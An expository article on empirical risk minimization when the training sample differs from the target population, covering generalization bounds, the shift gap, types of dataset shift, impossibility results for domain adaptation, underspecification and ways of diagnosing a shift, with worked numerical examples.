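# Empirical risk minimization when the training sample does not come from the target population

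## What empirical risk minimization promises and what it assumes

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) chooses, from a set of candidate models, the one with the lowest average loss on a sample of labelled examples. Most supervised learning follows this rule in some form. A spam filter learns from emails that people have already sorted, and a diagnostic model learns from patients whose illness doctors already know. Training consists largely of adjusting the model until it makes few mistakes on those cases. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* treats two older statistical methods, least squares and maximum likelihood, as special cases of ERM.

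Given enough examples and a set of models that is not too rich, the model that performs best on the sample provably performs almost as well as any model in the set on the population that the sample came from. People usually want to use the model on a different population, such as next year's emails or the patients of a different hospital. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey observes that textbook methods assume either that the two populations match or that a mismatch makes no difference.

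### Loss, risk and the minimizer

An example is a pair (x, y) of an input x, such as the text of an email, and a label y, such as "spam". A model h maps an input x to a prediction h(x). The loss ℓ(h(x), y) measures how bad that prediction is when the label is y. For yes-or-no labels, the usual choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. For numerical predictions, a common choice is the squared difference between the prediction and the label.

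Two distributions matter. The training distribution, S, is the one the training sample came from, including any labelling errors. The target distribution, T, is the one on which the model ought to do well, with correct labels. The population risk of a model is its expected loss under a named distribution:

R(h, S) = expected value of ℓ(h(x), y) when (x, y) comes from S (the *training risk*)

R(h, T) = expected value of ℓ(h(x), y) when (x, y) comes from T (the *target risk*)

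Nobody can compute either number exactly, because nobody has the distributions themselves. What anyone with the sample can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss over its n examples:

R̂(h) = [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)] / n

Practitioners often call the empirical risk the "training loss", which makes it easy to confuse with the training risk. The training risk is the expected loss under the distribution S, and the empirical risk is an estimate of it.

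The model class H is the set of models open to the learner, fixed before anyone looks at the sample: all linear rules, say, or all settings of the weights in one neural network. ERM returns

ĥ = the model h in H with the smallest R̂(h)

Suppose, for example, that inputs come in two types, common and rare. The label is 1 with probability 0.9 for the common type and 0.2 for the rare type. Under S, 95% of inputs are common and 5% are rare. Suppose also that the model must give every input the same label, so H contains only two models, "always 1" and "always 0". The training risk of "always 1" is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.135, and that of "always 0" is 0.865. On a sample of any reasonable size, ERM will pick "always 1", which is the right choice for the population the sample came from.

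### From one model to the best of many

Take a single model, fixed before the sample arrives. Its losses on the n examples are n independent draws of one random quantity whose expected value is R(h, S), so by the law of large numbers their average converges to R(h, S) as n grows. The law gives no rate. For that, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, turn to Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for losses between 0 and 1:

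probability that |R̂(h) − R(h, S)| > ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²)

With 10,000 examples, the right-hand side equals 5% at ε = 0.0136. So with 95% probability, the error rate of one fixed model on the sample lies within about 1.4 percentage points of its training risk.

But ERM uses the sample to choose the model, rather than fixing it in advance, so it may choose a model partly because that model got lucky on the sample. If 1,000 models guess labels by coin flip on a sample of 100 examples, each has a less than 0.2% chance of getting 35 or fewer wrong, but the chance that at least one does is about 83%. When that happens, ERM returns a model with an empirical error of 35% or less and a true error rate of 50%. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a more extreme example of this problem, known as overfitting, in which the learner must predict whether a papaya is tasty from its colour and softness.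 A model that memorizes the label of every papaya in the sample and answers "not tasty" to all others has an empirical risk of zero, but in their set-up its true error is one half.

What ERM needs, then, is a guarantee that covers all the models in H at once: with high probability, |R̂(h) − R(h, S)| ≤ ε for every h in H. Statisticians call this uniform convergence when ε can shrink to zero as the sample grows. Write h* for the model in H with the lowest training risk. The guarantee then yields

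R(ĥ, S) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε ≤ R̂(h*) + ε ≤ R(h*, S) + 2ε

The first and last steps use the uniform guarantee, and the middle step holds because no model has a lower empirical risk than ĥ. Vapnik stresses that uniform convergence is both necessary and sufficient for ERM to be consistent, meaning that the risk of the chosen model converges to the lowest in the class. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David write that uniform convergence is also necessary for a class to be learnable at all in binary classification, but not in more general problems.

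For a finite class the uniform guarantee takes one more line. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the chance that any of the |H| models strays by more than ε is at most 2|H| exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2|H|/δ) / 2n )

With 1,000 models, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln(40,000)/20,000), or about 0.023. So with 95% confidence, all thousand empirical risks lie within 2.3 percentage points of the corresponding training risks, and the chosen model is at most 4.6 points worse under S than the best of the thousand. The number of models has little effect because it enters through a logarithm, and a million models would widen the margin only to 3.0 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

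*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applies the same argument to AI agents that do machine-learning research. The agents tried up to 50 models against one validation set and learned only whether each attempt beat the best so far. With 5,000 validation examples, the margin for the first model is about 2.4 points. By the seventh improvement, about 14 million feedback histories could have led to the current model, but the margin has grown only to 4.7 points.

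Counting models works less well for a large neural network. A model with d parameters stored in 64 bits each belongs to a class of at most 2^(64d) members, which is finite, but the resulting margin is useless unless the examples far outnumber the parameters. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points to an old refinement. Before seeing the data, assign each model a prior probability P(h), with the probabilities summing to at most 1. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

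R(h, S) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

for every h in the class. If the prior favours models with short descriptions, a network that compresses to a small file gets a tight bound however many parameters it has. Wilson contrasts this with the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, two measures of how rich a class is, which penalize a class merely for being able to fit noise.

Extending the theory to language models took a further step, because they have far more parameters than training documents. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) describes bounds in which n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Requential Coding* (2026) uses a better compression scheme to reduce the certified gap to 0.26 nats per token (a nat is the unit of logarithmic loss) for a model with 247 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The theory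 of sampling error therefore works reasonably well, even for models it once seemed unable to cover.

### Where the proof uses the origin of the sample

The union bound holds for any events. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent, bounded losses, and it bounds the probability that their average is far from its expected value. The proof refers to the target population in only one step, where it equates the expected loss on a training example with the risk on that population. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David justify that step by assuming that every example is drawn independently from the distribution D that defines the risk.

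The step is true by definition if D is S, but it generally fails if D is T and T differs from S. The failure is easy to miss because the rest of the argument still holds. The empirical risk converges to R(h, S) at the same rate and with the same confidence.

An exercise in the same textbook considers independent examples whose inputs each come from a different distribution, with one correct labelling rule throughout. A similar bound then limits the probability that any model fits the sample perfectly but has a large error under the average of those distributions. So if three quarters of the scans in a sample come from one hospital, the guarantee applies to a population with that same proportion, whether or not such a population exists.

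The refinements rely on the same condition. Bertran and colleagues assume that their training and validation data come from one distribution. Wilson's theorem defines the expected risk as the expected value of the empirical risk, so its expected risk is the training risk. Vapnik assumes that inputs come from a "fixed but unknown" distribution and labels from a fixed conditional distribution. Later work has focused mostly on the distribution being unknown. Better compression tightens the link between empirical risk and training risk, but not between training risk and target risk.

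### Shift gap and sampling error

Adding and subtracting the training risk separates the two links:

R(h, T) − R̂(h) = [R(h, T) − R(h, S)] + [R(h, S) − R̂(h)]

The first bracket is the *shift gap* and the second is the *sampling error*. For a given model, the shift gap depends on S, T and the loss, but not on sample size, which appears only in the sampling error.

In the running example, let the target mix be 20% common type and 80% rare type, with the label probabilities within each type unchanged. The target risk of "always 1" is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.66, or 66%. "Always 0" would have had 34%. ERM has picked the worse of two models, with a shift gap of 52.5 percentage points. The finite-class bound for two models at 95% confidence gives the other half of the comparison:

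| Training examples | Largest sampling error (points, either direction) | Shift gap of "always 1" (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.8 | 52.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 52.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15 | 52.5 |

More data makes ERM more likely to choose the wrong model for the target. A sample of three examples has about a 5% chance of containing mostly 0s, in which case ERM chooses the model that suits the target. With a hundred examples, that chance is negligible.

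A shift gap can also be negative. For "always 0" it is −52.5 points, since its error falls from 86.5% to 34%. The harm here comes from the reversal in which of the two models has the lower error.

The gaps caused by real shifts are often smaller than this, but still far larger than sampling error. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% on the old test set to 72% on the new one. With 10,000 new images, sampling error explains only about one point of that drop at 95% confidence, and about two at 99.99%.

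Researchers had also tuned their models on the old test set for years, but this probably doesn't explain most of the drop. The ranking of the models barely changed, and the more accurate models, which tended to be the later ones, lost less accuracy than the early ones. Recht and colleagues conclude that most of the drop comes from a difference between the two distributions, which amounts to about ten points despite the care taken to make the datasets alike. The evidence against tuning is indirect, since it assumes that later models were tuned more to the old test set, but it is hard to see what else would produce that pattern.

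Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, prove a related division for ERM's excess target loss, which is the chosen model's target risk minus the lowest target risk in the class. Their upper bound has a statistical term that falls as 1/√n and two terms that do not depend on n. The first is the lowest achievable training risk minus the lowest achievable target risk. The second is a distance between S and T, multiplied by the maximum rate at which the loss can change between examples.

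An upper bound might be pessimistic, so they add a case in which the distance term is exact. The learner picks a number x between 0 and 1 and incurs the loss |1 − xz|, where z is the observation. Every training observation is z = 1, so ERM picks x = 1, with zero loss and no sampling error. If every target observation is z = 1.5, the loss becomes 0.5, which equals the distance between the training and target observations. Choosing x = 2/3 would have given zero loss on the target.

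### How the training and target distributions can differ

The remedies depend on which part of the distribution has changed. S(x) is the distribution of inputs under S, S(y) gives the class proportions, S(y | x) is the distribution of labels given an input, and S(x | y) is the distribution of inputs within a class. The same notation applies to T.

**Covariate shift** means that S(x) and T(x) differ while S(y | x) = T(y | x). Storkey's example in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* is a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily, but not the risk associated with any given habit.

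**Label shift** means that S(y) and T(y) differ while S(x | y) = T(x | y). Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a disease that becomes more or less prevalent while its symptoms stay the same. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones. In a study sample that is half sick, 89% of people with the symptom have the disease. In a population where 1% are sick, the figure is about 7%. So label shift normally also changes the label probabilities given an input, but the class proportions fully determine that change. The standard correction for both covariate shift and label shift is to give each example an importance weight equal to how many times more likely it is under T than under S.

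**Conditional shift** is the general case in which S(y | x) and T(y | x) differ. Dive into Deep Learning calls it concept shift and gives the diagnostic criteria for mental illness as an example. When psychiatrists revise those criteria, a patient with the same symptoms can receive a different label.

**Label noise** means that recorded labels differ from the correct ones, whether at random or systematically. Because T has correct labels by definition, label noise is a conditional shift even when the inputs are a perfect sample of the target. Using search keywords as labels is a common cause. Recht and colleagues found that many of the images a search returned had little or nothing to do with the query, so a dataset that used the query as the label without human checking would contain many errors. The harm from these errors depends on their pattern.

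Real cases do not always fit the category people assign them. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had blood from sick patients but little from healthy older men, so it recruited university students as the healthy group. The textbook calls this extreme covariate shift. By the definitions above, it is also a conditional shift, since nearly every older man in the sample was sick, while most older men in the population are not. The sampling depended on the label as well as the input. Storkey classifies such cases separately as sample selection bias, and notes that sample selection bias reduces to covariate shift only when selection does not depend on the label.

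The running example is a pure covariate shift, even though the share of 1s falls from 86.5% in training to 34% in the target. Label shift would not change the mix of inputs within each label, but here the share of the common type among inputs labelled 1 falls from 99% to 53%.

The result in this example is so stark partly because every model must give the same answer for all inputs. A model that could see the type, and answered 1 for the common type and 0 for the rare one, would have the lowest possible risk under both distributions, 10.5% in training and 18% on the target. With enough rare inputs in the sample, ERM would select this model, and the shift would make the training score too optimistic without changing the choice of model. Storkey argues on similar grounds that covariate shift is harmless to prediction when the class contains the true relation between inputs and labels. When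 the class does not contain it, its models must accept more errors on one type of input to make fewer on another, and ERM weights those errors by how common each type is in the sample.

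## Why training loss and held-out scores cannot reveal the gap

A model that is given an input's type handles the shift in the running example, but only if the recorded labels are correct. If they may be wrong, two very different situations can produce the same sample, and no calculation on the sample can show which one is real.

### Two worlds with the same sample

Suppose the mix of types is unchanged (95% common in training, 20% common on the target), and the common type still has label 1 with probability 0.9. But now 56% of the rare examples in the training distribution have label 1.

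In world A, the labels are correct, and the rare type has label 1 with probability 0.56. In world B, the true probability is still the original 0.2, but a recording fault has flipped 60% of the rare type's labels at random, so the share of recorded 1s is also 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56. World A is a pure covariate shift, and world B adds label noise.

A model that treats the types separately gives one answer for each, so H has four members. Two of them answer 0 for the common type and are wrong on more than 87% of training inputs. The other two are "always 1" and a split rule, which answers 1 for the common type and 0 for the rare one. Their training risks are

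always 1: 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.44 = 0.117

split rule: 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.56 = 0.123

The target risks follow in the same way from the target mix and the true label probabilities:

| Model | Training risk, both worlds | Target risk, world A | Target risk, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 11.7% | 37.2% | 66% |
| Split rule | 12.3% | 46.8% | 18% |

With enough data, ERM picks "always 1" in both worlds. In world A, no model does better than this on the target. In world B, "always 1" is wrong on the target about two times in three, while the split rule would be wrong less than one time in five. As before, a larger sample makes ERM more likely to choose "always 1" in world B.

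Since S is the same in both worlds, every possible sample is equally probable in both. Someone who gave world B a 10% probability before seeing the data should still give it 10% afterwards, however large the sample is. Unlabelled target inputs would not change this, because 80% of them are rare in either world.

The choice of model depends on those prior odds. If world B, where the rare labels are this badly wrong, has probability w, the expected target error is 37.2 + 28.8w percent for "always 1" and 46.8 − 28.8w percent for the split rule. These are equal at w = 1/6, so the split rule is the better choice for anyone who thinks w is higher than that, even though it has the higher training risk.

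### What the optimizer works with

Neural networks do not search H directly. Training starts from some initial weights θ and repeats a small correction many thousands of times:

θ ← θ − η × (average gradient of ℓ(h_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) over a batch of training examples)

Here η is the step size, and the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The right-hand side contains the current weights, some inputs and their recorded labels. A random seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the batches, and the target distribution does not appear anywhere in the procedure.

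If the same training program runs in world A and in world B, on the same sample with the same seed, the two finished models are identical. The weights agree after the first step, so the gradients agree at the second, and so on to the end. Everything that could be computed from the two runs is therefore also identical, including the loss curve, the size of the gradients and the model's confidence in its answers.

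By the same reasoning, any procedure that estimates the target error of "always 1" from the sample must return the same number in both worlds. The true errors are 37.2% and 66%, so the estimate is off by at least 14.4 points in one of the worlds.

Inspecting the finished model can still be useful. Someone who finds that a skin-cancer classifier relies on a surgeon's ink marks will rightly distrust it, because they know from outside the sample that the marks will be missing when the classifier is used on the target population.

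### Held-out data, cross-validation and more training

A held-out set is a part of the sample that the learner does not train on. Because those examples played no part in choosing the model, the model's average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of its training risk. This helps guard against overfitting, and would reveal it in the model that memorized every papaya.

But the held-out examples also come from S. In the running example, "always 1" has a held-out error of about 11.7% in both worlds. In world B it is the worse model, yet it scores better than the split rule, which has a held-out error of 12.3%. The rare labels in the held-out set contain the same errors as the training labels, so many of the split rule's correct answers count as mistakes.

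Cross-validation divides the sample into several parts, holds out each part in turn and averages the scores. The average depends less on any single split, but it still estimates risk under S. Collecting more examples in the same way reduces only the sampling error. Training for longer usually lowers the empirical risk, which helps on the target only to the extent that S resembles it.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes a text classifier trained by ERM that could use an actor cue correlated with the correct label. Its accuracy was 87.0% on test texts where the cue agreed with the label, 75.9% on texts without the cue, and 57.4% on texts where the cue pointed to the wrong label. A held-out set in which the cue usually agrees with the label would give a score near the top of that range.

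A preference for simple models would not reliably settle what the data leave open. In the running example it would favour "always 1", which ignores the type and is wrong in world B. Even without a shift, there is some doubt about how much simplicity explains. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a class of models, and that no theorem links the simplicity of one perfectly fitting model to good generalization. Wilson's bound, which is tighter for models with short descriptions under a prior fixed in advance, suggests that the link is closer than they allow. Both sides assume that new data come from the same distribution as the sample, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature.

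### Correct labels are not enough

World B involves wrong labels, but the problem can remain even when labels are correct and both distributions share a single labelling rule. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. Their learner receives labelled examples from S and unlabelled inputs from T. They ask whether covariate shift guarantees success when S and T are also close in one of two senses.

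One measure of closeness compares the inputs alone:

d(S, T) = 2 × the largest value of |S(h ≠ h′) − T(h ≠ h′)| over all pairs h, h′ in H

S(h ≠ h′) is the probability that the two models disagree on an input from S, and T(h ≠ h′) is the same for T. The distance runs from 0 to 2, and unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate it. The other measure is the joint error, which does involve labels:

λ = the lowest value of R(h, S) + R(h, T) over all h in H

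Let H be the set of threshold functions on a line, each of which outputs 1 for every input below some point t and 0 otherwise. Suppose 2m evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 are assigned alternately to T and S from left to right, starting with T. Each distribution is uniform over its m points. Every S point has the label 0 and every T point has the label 1. This is a covariate shift because a single rule labels all 2m points, although the labels it gives alternate along the line.

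The distance is tiny. Two thresholds disagree on exactly the points between them. In any run of neighbouring points, the number from S and the number from T differ by at most one, so the run's probabilities under S and T differ by at most 1/m. A run of a single point reaches that limit, which gives d = 2/m.

The joint error λ is nearly as large as it could be. A threshold with k of the T points below it misclassifies the other m − k. If k is at least 1, it also misclassifies the S points below it, of which there are at least k − 1. The two error rates add up to at least (m − k)/m + (k − 1)/m = 1 − 1/m. If k is 0, every T point is misclassified and the sum is at least 1. So λ = 1 − 1/m. With a thousand points per distribution, d is 0.002 and λ is 0.999. A threshold that is perfect on S then misclassifies at least 99.9% of the target.

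This alone shows that ERM can fail. To show that every learner can fail, the proof adds a second world with the same points and the same labels on S, but with the label 0 on every T point. The learner sees S points labelled 0 and T points without labels, so its data look the same in both worlds. Suppose it returns some rule, which need not be a threshold. For each T point the rule answers either 1 or 0, and that answer is wrong in exactly one of the two worlds. Hence

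(target error in one world) + (target error in the other) = 1

and at least one of the two errors is 1/2 or more.

The learner's rule depends on the sample drawn, but for every possible draw, the error is at least 1/2 in one world or the other. Each draw has the same probability in both worlds, so in at least one world, the draws that lead to an error of 1/2 or more have a combined probability of at least 1/2. This holds for every learner and every sample size m. Theorem 2 of the paper therefore shows that covariate shift and a small distance do not guarantee success. The model class does not cause the failure, because it contains a threshold with no target errors in either world.

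Theorem 1 covers the case where the joint error is small but the distance is not. Suppose S is spread over the line from 0 to 1, with label 1 on the first 97%, 0 on the next 2% and 1 on the last 1%. All T points lie in that last 1%, where they alternate with S points as before. If the T points have label 1, the rule "always 1" has a training risk of 2% and no target errors. If they have label 0, the rule that predicts 1 up to 0.97 and 0 beyond it has a training risk of 1% and no target errors. The joint error is therefore at most 2% in both cases. But the learner cannot tell the cases apart, and by the same count its target error is at least 1/2 in one of them. ERM picks the threshold at 0.97, which gets every target point wrong in the first case and right in the second. Reweighting the sample to resemble the target reverses these outcomes.

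Earlier work by Ben-David and others showed that a small distance and a small joint error together guarantee success, even for plain ERM and without assuming covariate shift. But the joint error includes the target risk, so nobody can compute it without labels from the target. It is 48.9% in world A and 30.3% in world B, even though the data are the same.

In the alternating-points construction, S and T have no points in common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general principle: if S gives a region no probability and nothing restricts the labels there, then no learner trained on S alone can guarantee a low target error. Requiring some overlap may not be enough. Ben-David and colleagues point out that their examples still work if S gives each T point a very small probability. If those probabilities add up to one in a million, a sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing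 no T point. A large enough sample would solve that problem, but it would not help in world B, where the sample already contains plenty of the rare type and the fault is in its labels.

### When the data determine target accuracy

Estimating how well a given model does on the target is, in general, no easier than finding a good model for it. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, suppose that S and the distribution of target inputs are fully known. Their Proposition 1 states that, with no restriction on the classifier, its target accuracy is identifiable if and only if the target's labelling rule T(y | x) is identifiable.

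If the labelling rule is known, anyone can calculate the accuracy of any classifier. If two different rules for yes-or-no labels both fit everything known, the data leave the accuracy of at least one classifier undetermined. A classifier that answers 1 wherever the first rule makes label 1 more likely than the second rule does, and 0 everywhere else, is more accurate under the first rule. The difference in accuracy is the average absolute difference between the two rules' probabilities of label 1. In worlds A and B, the classifier that always answers 1 is an example, because the rules agree on the common type and either answer gives the same result there. Its accuracy differs between the two worlds by 0.8 × (0.56 − 0.2) = 28.8 percentage points.

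Assumptions about the shift can restore identifiability, but different assumptions give different answers. For example, suppose a symptom appears in 80% of people who have a disease and 10% of people who don't. In a study sample that is half sick, the rule "sick if the symptom is present" is wrong 15% of the time. Suppose also that 10.7% of the target population has the symptom, and that nobody has tested them for the disease.

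If this is a label shift, the symptom rate implies that 1% of the population is sick, and the rule's error rate is 10.1%. If it is a covariate shift, the chance of disease is still 89% with the symptom and 18% without it, so about 26% of the population is sick and the error rate is 17.4%. Common sense about the disease would probably be enough to tell which shift occurred, but the study data and the symptom rate are not. Garg and colleagues prove the same thing with two bell curves, and conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

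Researchers have since looked for weaker assumptions that still suffice. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) proves that the target distribution is identifiable for one broader family of shifts. The proof requires, among other things, that every class occur in the target and that no class's input distribution be a weighted combination of the others. These conditions concern the populations themselves, so a user needs some reason to believe they hold.

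### Networks that fit random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, made it widely known how little a low training loss guarantees. The researchers took standard image collections, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained ordinary networks without changing any settings. The networks still reached a low training loss, even though the random labels left nothing to learn and the researchers had expected training to stall or slow down a lot.

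On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, a network with 1.65 million weights reached 100% training accuracy when trained on random labels, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, which is chance level. The same network trained on the true labels also reached 100% training accuracy, and its test accuracy was 85.75%. On ImageNet, which has about a million training images and a thousand classes, a larger network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels.

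Zhang and colleagues also varied the proportion of corrupted labels from none to all. The networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly in every case, but their test error rose steadily towards 90% as the proportion increased. A final training error of zero was therefore compatible with any proportion of corrupted labels.

A held-out set would have caught the extreme case, where all labels are random. Every model then has a training risk of 90%, so the gap between that and an empirical risk of zero is sampling error. World B's label errors are harder to detect because they follow a pattern that the model can learn, and the held-out labels follow the same pattern.

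In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on one fixed set of random CIFAR-10 labels, each from different initial weights. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images, they grew more confident and disagreed more with one another as training went on, and their accuracy was near chance. Attri and Guth estimate that, for very large datasets, networks must see each image about 35 times to reach 95% training accuracy on random labels, compared with about 10 times on true labels.

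Slow fitting and disagreement between retrained networks can both be signs of bad labels, so they are worth looking for. But their absence does little to show that the labels are good. The training curves are the same in worlds A and B, and with plenty of data, retraining would produce "always 1" every time.

### Equal held-out scores, unequal models

In the two-worlds argument, the data determine one model, and only its target risk is uncertain. Often the data do not determine the model either. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data. Which one it returns may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed.

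The paper's simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so the two settings fit the early data equally well. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infectious under the first setting, compared with about 4.5% under the second.

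D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard neural network for classifying images, on ImageNet, varying only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of those images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images gave little indication of which copies would be most accurate on the pixelated ones.

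Pretraining on far more images helped, but did not remove the effect. Thirty copies of a larger model averaged 86.2% on the ordinary test and 55.5% on the pixelated images, with standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.8 points. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects in varied settings, the standard deviation was smaller, at 0.2 points for ResNet-50 and 0.5 for the larger model. Pixelation is artificial, and the ObjectNet results suggest that more natural shifts can separate the copies much less.

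The same paper includes cases closer to real use. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Another experiment used the language model BERT, with five pretraining runs and twenty fine-tuning runs from each. The resulting models rated how similar two sentences are, and their agreement with human judges varied only between 0.87 and 0.90. But the models also associated occupations with men or women, and the correlation between those associations and actual US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

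Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, explain this with photographs of birds in nature and cars in cities. A model can label them correctly by recognizing either the object or the background. If object and background nearly always go together in the sample, held-out data from the same source cannot distinguish the two strategies, but only recognizing the object works for a bird in a street. They conclude that, without further assumptions, held-out scores from the training domain are not a reliable way to choose a model for a different domain.

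Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found a more extreme case in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, they adapted one pretrained model six times to 460 hours of read audiobooks, changing only the seed. Word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out audiobook recordings, but by as much as 8.57 points on Common Voice, a separate collection of recordings. The seed with the best audiobook score had the worst Common Voice score, though with six runs this may be partly chance.

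The study also tested two usual remedies, longer training and more data, this time looking at how far error rates differed between groups of speakers. Training for three passes over the data instead of one left the audiobook error unchanged and made the differences between seeds somewhat larger. Going from 100 to 460 hours of similar recordings also increased the differences between seeds, while going to 960 hours with more varied recordings reduced them but did not remove them. This fits the two-worlds argument that more examples help if they add conditions the sample lacked, although the study could not cleanly separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

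Variation between seeds also weakens comparisons between different models. A significant difference between two models may mean little if two runs of the same model can also differ significantly. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation to a statistical test for medical-imaging models and finds, in simulations, that stronger evidence is then needed to claim that one model outperforms another.

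### Whether real shifts are this bad

One objection is that real shifts are not adversarial. Nobody arranges labels on alternate points to defeat a learner, and models often carry over to new data. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set, accuracy fell but the ranking of the models barely changed, so the old test was still a good guide to which model to use. Ben-David and colleagues themselves write that adaptation clearly works in practice. Garg and colleagues prove that no method can always predict target accuracy, but on a range of benchmarks their own method predicts it two to four times more accurately than earlier ones.

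The theorems therefore give no reason to expect a model to fail badly under any particular shift. They show that when a model does carry over, its success depends on some fact about S and T that the training data could not have confirmed. Recht and colleagues collected and labelled new images, which is how they learned that the models' ranking held.

The difficulty remains when one averages over the possible distributions and labelling rules instead of taking the worst case. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) assumes that these are drawn at random, with probabilities the learner knows. In one of its examples, the correct label is 1 above a cut-off c and 0 below it, and c is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Training inputs lie between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, and target inputs lie between −1 and 1. Wherever c is, all the training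 inputs on the left have label 0 and all those on the right have label 1, so the labels contain no information about c.

A learner can do no better than to guess that c is 0. It then misclassifies the target inputs between 0 and the true cut-off, a fraction |c|/2 of the total. Since |c| averages 1/2, the average error is 25%, even with unlimited training data and unlimited unlabelled target inputs. If the training inputs extend inwards to −1/2 and 1/2, the learner can locate c exactly in half of cases, and the average error drops to about 6%.

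Another of their examples supports the objection. The training and target inputs do not overlap, but the learner knows that the boundary between the classes runs through the middle of the target inputs. It can find that middle from unlabelled inputs and learn from the training labels which side is which, so its error is zero. This works because the learner knows how the target relates to the sample, and no amount of training data could replace that knowledge.

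In practice, methods that use such regularities fail when the regularities no longer hold. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of accuracy prediction, found that current methods fail when the shift changes the mix of subgroups and the training data contain a strong spurious correlation. This situation can arise without an adversary if two things usually occurred together in the sample.

Financial markets are another case where nobody designs the shift to fool a particular model. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, treats a market as switching between calm and crisis, and writes the shift gap as a product:

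shift gap = (crisis share in future − crisis share in training) × (risk in crisis − risk in calm)

With the rare type in place of crises, the same formula gives a gap in world A of (0.80 − 0.05) × (0.44 − 0.10) = 25.5 points. Poudel tested a penalty based on this formula on 25 years of global stock indices. The penalty tracked the real gaps fairly well when it was calculated afterwards from the actual proportion of crisis days, with a rank correlation of 0.729. It had no significant correlation with them when it was calculated from the training period alone, because the training data showed what a crisis looked like but not what proportion of days in the next period would be crisis days.

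## Finding out what differs between the sample and the target

The proportion of crisis days in the next period is a fact about the target, so learning it takes evidence from outside the training sample. The easiest evidence to get is usually the history of the sample, meaning how examples got into it and where their labels came from. Unlabelled target inputs tend to be harder to get, and correctly labelled target examples are the hardest. It makes sense to use them in that order, because the easier evidence shows where target labels would be most useful.

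### How the examples and labels came about

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) lists common reasons for a shift. Inputs can differ because the two datasets come from different times or places, because the sample under-represents some groups, or because the population has changed. The labels for a given input can differ because of measurement errors, new user behaviour, or a change in how common some unrecorded factor is. People who know how the data came about can often answer questions about all of these causes. For example, one of the paper's test cases imitates a survey taken near a college campus, which reaches too many people aged 25 or under. Someone who asked where the interviews took place would probably suspect this before running a test.

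It also helps to check which records were removed from the sample. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, use hourly readings from an air-quality sensor on an Italian city road. They drop every hour with a missing value, as many analysts would, which removes 2,013 of the 9,357 hours. If the instruments failed more often in some kinds of weather, the remaining hours contain too little of that weather.

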